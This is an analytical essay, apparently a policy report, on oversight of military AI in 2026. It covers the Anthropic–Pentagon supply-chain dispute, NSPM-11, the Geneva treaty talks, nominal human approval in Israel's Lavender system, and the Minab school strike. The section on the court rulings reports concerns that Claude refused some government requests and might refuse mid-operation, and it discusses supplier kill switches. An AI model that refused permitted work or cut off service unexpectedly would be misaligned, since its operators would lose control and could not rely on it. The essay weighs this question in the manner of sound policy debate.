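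Horowitz adds that most people know little about foreign policy, so they may have hardly thought about the answers they give pollsters. To punish a government for a particular strike, voters would also need to know that it happened and that software chose the target. A scandal does not always lead to penalties, as the 2021 Kabul strike showed.

Politicians may still act before voters do, because they can foresee a scandal. Liang attributes the Senate's recent interest in autonomous weapons to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy. That interest led to the human-control provisions in the Senate's draft defence bill. Public opinion may therefore matter most when it gives legislators a reason to do something they already favour.

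### A supplier that refused

A supplier can put more immediate pressure on a military because it controls something the military wants now. The Pentagon was already using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department on 9 January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of its systems. He also barred military contractors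 from doing business with the company, and President Trump banned it across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She wrote that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company and could not articulate a basis for believing that it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

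On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the reasoning. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the model had refused some requests from government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He also rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

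Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic was an American company that had been open about the restrictions in its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a threat to national security.

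The majority had a real operational problem in mind, which is that a model trained to refuse certain uses may do so in the middle of an operation. If the company sets the limit only in a contract, it can complain or sue when the military breaks the contract, but the software keeps working. For a commander, an unexpected refusal is also a loss of control, and during a missile attack it could kill people. However, a model that refuses to pick targets is dangerous in this way only if someone has already made it part of a weapon, and a commander who knows about the limit in advance can use something else.

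### The president's rules for suppliers

NSPM-11, the June White House memorandum that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, contains rules to stop suppliers from obstructing military uses of AI. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which troops depend. It also prohibits companies from making material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

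The rule about changes should help the military keep control of its weapons. If a company updates the software of a drone that has already passed its reviews, the drone may become better at recognising rocket launchers but worse at recognising ambulances, and the old test results would no longer be a good guide. The ban on remote switches is also justified, because an enemy who broke into the company could use the same switch. But the ban removes a possible safeguard, since a company that discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the government and hope that someone stops using the drone.

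NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, as far as the law allows. This also applies to subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They can make exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it, but the agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

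It is unclear how much a company would have to do to lose its contracts. A single refusal is probably not a repeated pattern. It is also unclear whether a restriction that a company openly builds in before delivery counts as a capability to "prevent use". This uncertainty may deter cautious companies from refusing or from building in restrictions.

The memorandum also weakens suppliers by telling agencies to buy advanced models from several companies. The only supplier of a capability could stop a project by refusing, but if four suppliers each had an independent, even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16. In reality their decisions would influence each other, and Anthropic's losses may make the others less willing to refuse.

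### A warning or a veto

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they may know more about the risks than the buyer does. Anthropic's engineers know how they trained Claude and have seen it fail in many settings. The Pentagon is short of such specialists and more eager to use the technology, so it may pay too little attention to signs that the technology is not ready.

A promise to use AI only lawfully would not fully address Anthropic's concern. No law prohibits autonomous weapons as such, and the main American safeguards for them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore also accepts future changes to the directive.

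The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question the defense secretary and cut the budget, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's management. Suppliers might also set limits for worse reasons than safety. For example, a company with large sales in China could refuse to support the defence of Taiwan to protect those sales. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might not know which weapons would work in a particular war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the appeal ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

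This argument is much stronger against a company that cuts off software during a war than against one that declines to sell it. The government needs to know that what it buys will work as agreed. It can usually get that assurance by refusing a contract with unacceptable limits and buying from a competitor. Hegseth's attempt to stop all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic went well beyond this and would have punished the company in markets unrelated to weapons.

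Americans leaned towards the company in the February poll. After pollsters described the conflict, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. But when asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

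Suppliers could influence safety without a veto if they had to warn the government in writing about the conditions in which their software fails, and a named official had to answer the warning before the weapon reached the troops. The official could not then claim ignorance after an accident, which would make recklessness or neglect easier to prove.

Companies would have to believe they could give such warnings safely. According to the appeals court, they can criticise the Pentagon as long as they accept its terms, but according to Lin, the government punished Anthropic for the criticism itself. A supplier that finds Lin more convincing has a good commercial reason not to voice its doubts.

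### The talks in Geneva

Other states have been trying to agree on limits that would apply to every military, so that no country has to accept them alone. In early September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it should be legally binding. In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved, with the support of 163 states, a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

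The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Instead, the conference told the experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and to recommend its legal form.

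The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries backed a treaty during the conference. Anews reports that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Opponents of new rules argue that the existing duties to spare civilians and take precautions are enough. Supporters reply that these duties are too general because they don't specify how long a drone may search or how predictable its software has to be.

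A treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without the countries that build most of them, and consensus helps because those countries are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. But requiring their consent also lets them weaken or delay the rules. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress.

Governments that want a stronger treaty can negotiate it elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start the process. Canada and other countries negotiated a landmine ban outside the same convention after talks under it produced only limited restrictions in 1996. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. The United States still used almost no anti-personnel mines in the following two decades, although it may have had little need for them. Binding rules can also lose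 support when countries feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

Public opinion has a legal role in these debates. Under the Martens clause in Additional Protocol I, people remain protected by the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate this standard. Horowitz thinks it is too early to say so, because opinions change with how a question is framed. The 2022 drone experiment also suggests that much of the public may no longer want a ban if autonomous weapons become more accurate than people.

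### What a non-binding instrument could do

An agreement without legal force could still affect what militaries do. If it recommended limits on a weapon's search area and running time, for example, the lawyers who review new weapons could ask why a drone did not meet them. Legislators could copy the limits into national law. An ally could make them a condition for hosting the drone at its bases. After a mistaken strike, investigators could compare the commander's decisions with those limits, and the commander would find it harder to say that nobody could have known what was expected.

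For the countries that object, a binding instrument differs less from a non-binding one than it may seem, because a new protocol to the convention would bind only the states that accept it. The United States and Russia could stay out. Their resistance to negotiations suggests that they expect a protocol to harm their interests even if they never join. They may worry that it would stigmatise their weapons, or that allies who joined would refuse to take part in some joint operations.

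If an agreement is very narrow, its content matters more than its legal form. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. Under these rules, a predictable drone that hunts rocket launchers could be legal, but only with limits on its use. An agreement based on China's much narrower 2022 description of unacceptable weapons would let governments claim to have dealt with the problem while changing almost nothing.

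Two more years of talks could also become an excuse to postpone national rules, especially for governments that are deploying the weapons in the meantime. The talks have not solved the problem of verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but a supervised drone and an unsupervised one may look identical. A state could promise that a person watches every attack and then remove that person with a software update, and other states probably could not tell.

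## When the human in the loop has no real control

A state could keep a promise that a person approves every attack and still leave the decisions to software. Suppose a new rule requires human approval of each target, and inspectors check only for a signature. A force could comply by slowing down until its analysts have time to examine every target, or it could hire one more person to press an "approve" button, which costs a single salary and causes no delay. That person has only nominal control. If they never catch an error, the force complies with the rule but has as many failures as before.

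American policy creates a similar temptation, because Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. A force could argue that a drone counts as semi-autonomous because an operator clicks on each target the software proposes, however briefly the operator looks. Reviewers could reply that a click is not an "appropriate" level of human judgment, but the directive doesn't set a minimum time for making one.

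### What an approver needs

A human approver needs time, but more time would help little if everything on the screen came from the software under review. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported on an Israeli unit that had to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less, the system showed a green light, which was enough to send the building to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb it.

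A building that normally housed 40 people could therefore show green with ten of them at home. The true number might be higher, because the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. A soldier in the unit was stunned by how crude the method was, but a commander who saw only the green light would have had no reason to question it.

An approver also has to know where the software tends to fail. According to the Post, Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and an Israeli system could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. An analyst who knows that will read the transcript before trusting the result. Senior Israeli commanders would have struggled to apply such knowledge, because their intelligence reports did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm.

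The approver must also be free to refuse. In Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, an Israeli intelligence officer recalled constant demands to "bring us more targets". Paperwork can also discourage refusal. Under the Pentagon's counter-drone memo, refusing takes a signed explanation while approving takes one click, which gives a tired analyst with doubts a reason to approve.

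### Three minutes or twenty seconds

If software produces 200 recommendations during a ten-hour shift, an analyst who takes no breaks can spend three minutes on each. At 1,800 recommendations, the analyst has only 20 seconds for each. The times in this table are invented, but they illustrate which checks the analyst would no longer have time to do.

| Check | Time | Running total | Fits in 3 minutes? | Fits in 20 seconds? |
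|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the software's summary | 10 s | 10 s | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm basic details, such as the person's sex | 5 s | 15 s | Yes | Yes |
| Search the no-strike list | 15 s | 30 s | Yes | No |
| Look at the latest image of the site | 40 s | 70 s | Yes | No |
| Read one original source, such as a transcript | 90 s | 160 s | Yes | No |
| Read a second, independent source | 90 s | 250 s | No | No |

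The analyst with 20 seconds can confirm little more than that the software's form is properly filled in. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, the three-minute check catches half of the errors and the 20-second check catches one in 20. Ten errors then go undetected among the 200 recommendations checked in the slower shift, and 171 among the 1,800 checked in the faster one. A ninefold increase in recommendations therefore produces about 17 times as many undetected errors.

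Nine analysts could handle the 1,800 recommendations at three minutes each, so the 20 seconds result from someone's decision about staffing and pace. Software makes it tempting to cut staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, with only 20 people. A comparable targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than 2,000. Much of that reduction may be harmless, since software can sort images and move data faster than clerks, but it becomes dangerous if the staff cut include the people who would have questioned a target.

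### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's output without checking it properly (automation bias). They may also reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

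Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a teammate then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

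People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A short training course could make operators rely on software more, if it has the same effect as a little everyday experience. The study can't show whether this would happen, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The 16% figure is also less certain than the others because few participants scored near the top of the scale.

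Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these rates measure reliance, not error. To measure errors directly, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier images, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets made a mistake by following the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

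The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the similar members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, but it does not show how officers would act in a war. The cadets were volunteers, most had not yet led troops, and no one was pressing them for more targets. The researchers suspect that West Point's training helped, but they did not test its effect.

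Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates people's distrust. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice counted, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer may have been counted as rejecting the advice.

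Analysts working through a targeting queue probably find it harder to judge independently than the participants in this experiment did. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst who receives a list of suspects from software sees the machine's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree. Very reliable software may make disagreement even less likely. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

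### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations that human control was only nominal concern two systems that Israel used in Gaza after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) points analysts to buildings and other objects that may have a military use, and Lavender helps them find suspected militants. The Post reports that Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts could produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year before the Gospel, and that the machine generated 100 a day.

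Abraham (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They alleged that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind them. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

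According to Abraham, the officers knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Ynetnews reports that this figure came from an internal check of a random sample, after which the army approved extensive use of the system. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have caught only the errors in which the software had marked a woman.

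The Post's sources gave a more mixed account. Vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation when they write that the claim about seconds-long reviews was probably wrong. The investigation does not support that conclusion, because another source said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. Practice may well have varied between units and from week to week.

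The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) calls the claim that these systems select targets autonomously "completely false" in a statement it last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

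In a reply published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF had also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But three people told the Post that Lavender scores how likely someone is to be a militant.

The accounts of review times conflict less directly, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require analysts to check every target while setting a pace that makes this impossible. The IDF's statement gives no figures for how long reviews took, how many suggestions analysts rejected or how many people it attacked by mistake. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts of +972's unnamed sources.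 Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but that does not show how carefully analysts checked the results.

The length of the list alone would not have forced anyone to review targets in seconds. Spending three minutes on each of 37,000 names would take 1,850 hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" early in the war, according to the Post. A hundred of them could have done that work in two ten-hour shifts, or spent an hour on each name and finished in 37 days. The soldiers had other work, and information about where someone is quickly goes out of date, but if reviews took 20 seconds, somebody had decided not to delay the bombing for longer ones.

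If commanders knew about a 10% error rate and accepted it, they were still in control when those errors killed people, because the system was doing what they expected. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, experts similarly attribute the destruction to human decisions about how to use the software. Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. The Israeli rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, told the Post that the limit rose to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually. An analyst working through a queue of names doesn't decide what error rate or how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

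### Who takes the blame

The analyst's name may still be the one on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

The operators at Three Mile Island are one example, and Memex, the blog of the columnist John Naughton, also lists the safety driver in an Uber test car. In 2018 the car was driving itself in Arizona when it killed a woman crossing the road. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was in control and relied on the safety driver to react, but she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.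 She was hardly blameless, but Uber chose to depend on someone staying alert for hours while a machine did the work, which people are bad at.

In a targeting cell, blaming the analyst helps the designer, who can point out that a trained person approved the software's output. It also helps the senior officer who set the pace. Suppose this officer would face an average penalty of 25.65 units for a failure, the figure used in the earlier kinetic example. If an approver who had no time to check takes 70% of the blame, the officer's expected penalty falls to about 7.7 units. Failures are just as frequent, but the officer has much less reason to slow down. Command responsibility would not usually change this, because an analyst's honest mistake is not a crime that the officer failed to prevent.

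The American military record fits Elish's argument only partly. The US military disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns or the 2021 Kabul strike. In experiments by Zwald and colleagues, respondents blamed a drone's operator less when the drone had more autonomy. The blame may therefore disappear instead of falling on the operator. Even then, a nominal approver helps senior officers, who can tell critics of autonomous weapons that a human made the decision and tell prosecutors that the human made an honest mistake.

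### Making approval mean something

Supporters of human approval reply that better interfaces, training and records can make it a real check. Research on interfaces partly supports them. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce automation bias get people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A screen that shows a one-line reason for each target might therefore do more harm than good. Hiding the software's conclusion until the analyst has looked at the evidence and recorded a view would probably work better.

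A force can also measure whether its approvers catch mistakes. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A targeting cell could plant recommendations it knows are wrong and block them before anyone acts on them. Two planted errors in each 200-target shift would give 40 tests in 20 shifts. An analyst who catches 30 of the 40 is a real check on the system, but one who catches only two is approving nearly all the planted errors.

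The rejection rate is even easier to calculate. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and analysts reject 0.5% of its recommendations, they catch at most one error in 20. The force should not turn the rejection rate into a quota, because analysts could meet it by rejecting targets at random. Figures like these would also help show whether US forces heed the 2026 targeting doctrine's warning about relying too heavily on AI.

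Records would make it harder to blame only the analyst. The targeting logs in the Senate's draft defence bill would not be enough, because they would not show whether a person had time to read them. A more useful record would also include how long the analyst spent on each recommendation, which sources they opened, and which officer set the number they had to handle.

More human involvement doesn't always mean fewer errors. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification, according to Kahn and colleagues. If software is right 90% of the time and hurried analysts are right 75% of the time, always following the analysts would raise the error rate from 10% to 25%. An approver helps only by noticing something that the software missed. The IDF argues that its tools make intelligence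 analysis more precise, and where that is true, it is a good reason to use them. But it doesn't justify claiming that someone checked a target when they had no time to check it.

If tests show that approvers catch almost none of a system's errors, a force can hire more approvers or reduce the number of recommendations they review. If it will do neither, it should treat the system as autonomous. In the United States, that would usually mean sending a weapon to senior officials for a review it might otherwise have avoided. Those officials would have to decide whether the weapon's error rate was acceptable without counting on the approver to lower it.

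## Kinetic operations: harm is visible, the machine's part in it is not

When a missile destroys the wrong building, neighbours hear it, families look for the dead and journalists can photograph the ruins, so outsiders can often trace the harm to a military force. It is much harder to trace it to a failure of control, because evidence at the scene seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target.

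### What a strike leaves behind

Investigators can often identify the weapon from its fragments. A piece of a fin or circuit board may carry a part number, and sometimes only one side in a war has that weapon, which helps to identify the attacker. The shape of a crater gives a rough idea of the angle of impact. Satellite images help to date the attack, and earlier images may show playgrounds or parked tanks at the site. Investigators can work out where a video was filmed by matching its landmarks to a map. Casualty lists and witnesses help to establish who was there and whether any were fighters.

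This evidence can rule out some explanations. If several missiles hit the middle of one building, they probably did not go astray, so the mistake was in the choice of target. But the damage would look the same whether an operator clicked on the building in a video feed, an analyst copied its coordinates from an old file, or software classified it as a barracks.

The wreck of a drone that can pick its own targets does not show whether it picked the one it attacked, because many such drones can also attack a target that an operator picks. The explosion usually destroys the memory that would show which mode the drone was in.

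Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that software chose the target. Journalists can often find a drone fragment, but if it is equally likely to turn up whether or not software made the choice, the estimate stays at 30%. The attacker has the log, and if it showed that the operator sent no commands in the last ten minutes, which might be nine times as likely if software made the choice, the estimate would rise to about 79%.

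### Kabul, 2021

The US military defended a drone strike in Kabul for almost three weeks, even though it had its own video of the strike. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard. US Central Command (Centcom), which was responsible for the operation, said the strike had prevented an imminent attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and cited secondary explosions as a sign that the car had carried explosives. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called the strike "righteous".

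The New York Times published a reconstruction on 10 September. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and security cameras at his office had filmed him and his colleagues loading containers of water into the car. The reporters and the weapons experts they consulted found no sign of a second large blast in the courtyard, such as collapsed walls. A week later the head of Centcom admitted that the strike was a mistake and had killed ten civilians.

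An Air Force general then reviewed the strike. He found errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes), but no violation of the law of war. In December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody.

People chose this target after following the car for about eight hours. Outsiders can be fairly confident that people made the choice because the United States flies these drones by remote control and the military described what the strike team had seen and believed. The debris in the courtyard and the office footage would have looked the same if software had matched the Toyota to a suspected bomber's car.

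### Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people rests on a few sentences in a 2021 UN report on Libya. The panel monitoring the arms embargo wrote that government forces had driven back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, and that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

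The remains of a Kargu-2 showed that the Turkish drone had reached Libya. But the panel's remark about programming describes what the weapon could do. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had picked a target by itself in a particular attack, and it did not document a death caused by the drone. The manufacturer, STM, says an operator has to choose the target, although its advertising had described both autonomous and manual use.

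Later writers have often left out this doubt. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* calls the Kargu-2 the first weapon the UN identified as operating autonomously. The UN panel did use that label, but showing what happened in a given attack would require the launch unit's records or an intact memory chip.

Victims may not need that answer to hold a state responsible. The same article describes how a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from Eritrean landmines, even though nobody was controlling the mines when they exploded. The answer matters more for preventing the next mistake. The force can retrain or replace a careless operator, but that would not fix software that confuses lorries with tanks.

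### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. President Trump initially blamed Iran.

The physical evidence soon pointed to the United States. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters) reported within days that American military investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. Israel was attacking missile sites in western Iran while the United States covered the south. A munitions expert who looked at satellite images and videos for Reuters could tell that several explosive weapons had hit the school and the base, but cautioned that investigators would normally need weapon remnants to determine who was responsible.

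Weapons specialists later identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which neither Israel nor Iran is known to have. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), published by the activist outlet YAC News, quotes a UN fact-finding mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact". The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. A guidance failure is therefore an unlikely explanation.

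Physical evidence does not always settle who carried out an attack. The mission also blamed the United States for a strike the same day on a sports centre in the Iranian city of Lamerd, but Centcom had said in March that it launched no strikes there.

#### How many died

Most published death tolls for Minab are between 150 and 180. Iran's judiciary announced on 3 March that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but the 66 boys and 54 girls it listed add up to 120, as Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows. The judiciary also listed 26 teachers and four parents. Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Iranian authorities put the total at 168, and Iranian state media now say 123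 of them were children. In March, The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

An Iranian embassy has claimed 168 dead *children*, apparently by counting everyone killed as a pupil. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist objected that all the figures then came from the regime and that the number of graves in satellite images did not match them. Drop Site's interviews partly address this objection. Even the lowest of these counts would make Minab far deadlier than Kabul, so uncertainty about the exact number barely weakens the case for an inquiry.

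#### What software did

The fullest account of the targeting is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The school's land had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and by 2018 there were play markings on the ground. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

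The site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, therefore went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets. Maven, made by the American firm Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan attacks. The school came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff used to take hours to prepare such lists, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. The officials said some people at Centcom relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence.

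American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so even careful reviewers could have missed something. If 1% of 1,000 target files were dangerously out of date and reviewers caught 90% of those, they would still miss one. If haste reduced the share they caught to 50%, they would miss five.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In a June report by Bloomberg News, which NDTV republished, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". In November a former CIA director said he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI, according to NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026). These statements are compatible with the investigators' account, because a person can make the final decision and still trust the software too much.

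Outsiders do not know whether Maven's algorithms ranked the school as a target or only displayed a choice that staff had made, who approved the strike, or how long that person examined the file. The UN mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, someone may have had a recent reason to attack the building, and the old label would only partly explain the strike.

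A Tomahawk flies to a location that its users set, and the missiles at Minab apparently did so. In that narrow sense, they remained under control. But if CSIS is right that targeting software should itself count as a weapon system, the commanders had poor control of Maven, because people who expected it to catch outdated data could not foresee what it would do with an old label.

More software might also have saved the school. It had a website and was labelled on online maps, so software that automatically compares targets with public maps, which some targeting experts hope for, could have flagged it for a person to check.

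#### An investigation without a report

By mid-March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had blamed a targeting mistake based on outdated data. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a fuller investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said in September that the investigation had been nearly finished for months.

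In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until at least after the November midterms, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was still under way. The Pentagon appears not to have released the report as of early December, nine months after the strike, and the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

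The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could therefore delay the deadline by leaving the investigation formally open, whereas a fixed date would be harder to avoid.

The UN mission found that American forces had gone "beyond negligence" and acted recklessly, which can sometimes be enough for a war crime. But the mission needed only reasonable grounds for its conclusion, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and it cannot punish anyone. Iran says it has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites Iranian state media. American courts are unlikely to hear such a claim because the US government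 has immunity.

The Iranian embassy in South Africa has already publicly threatened two officers of the destroyer it accuses of launching the missiles, but they may be the wrong people to blame. If the Los Angeles Times' sources are right, the important mistakes happened before the crew received the target. Outsiders can identify a ship much more easily than the person who failed to update a database.

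### The people who count civilian harm

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's capacity to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. Congress created an office for this work in 2022. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued an instruction, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, that made this work part of ordinary operations. Commanders were to consider civilians when planning attacks, assess reports of harm afterwards, and respond to harm they had caused, for example by acknowledging it or making condolence payments.

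Specialists in the commands could map where civilians lived, estimate how many might be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review of targets was optional but had become routine by the time Hegseth took office. He then cut the staff of several of these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' sources attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the remaining staff out of planning.

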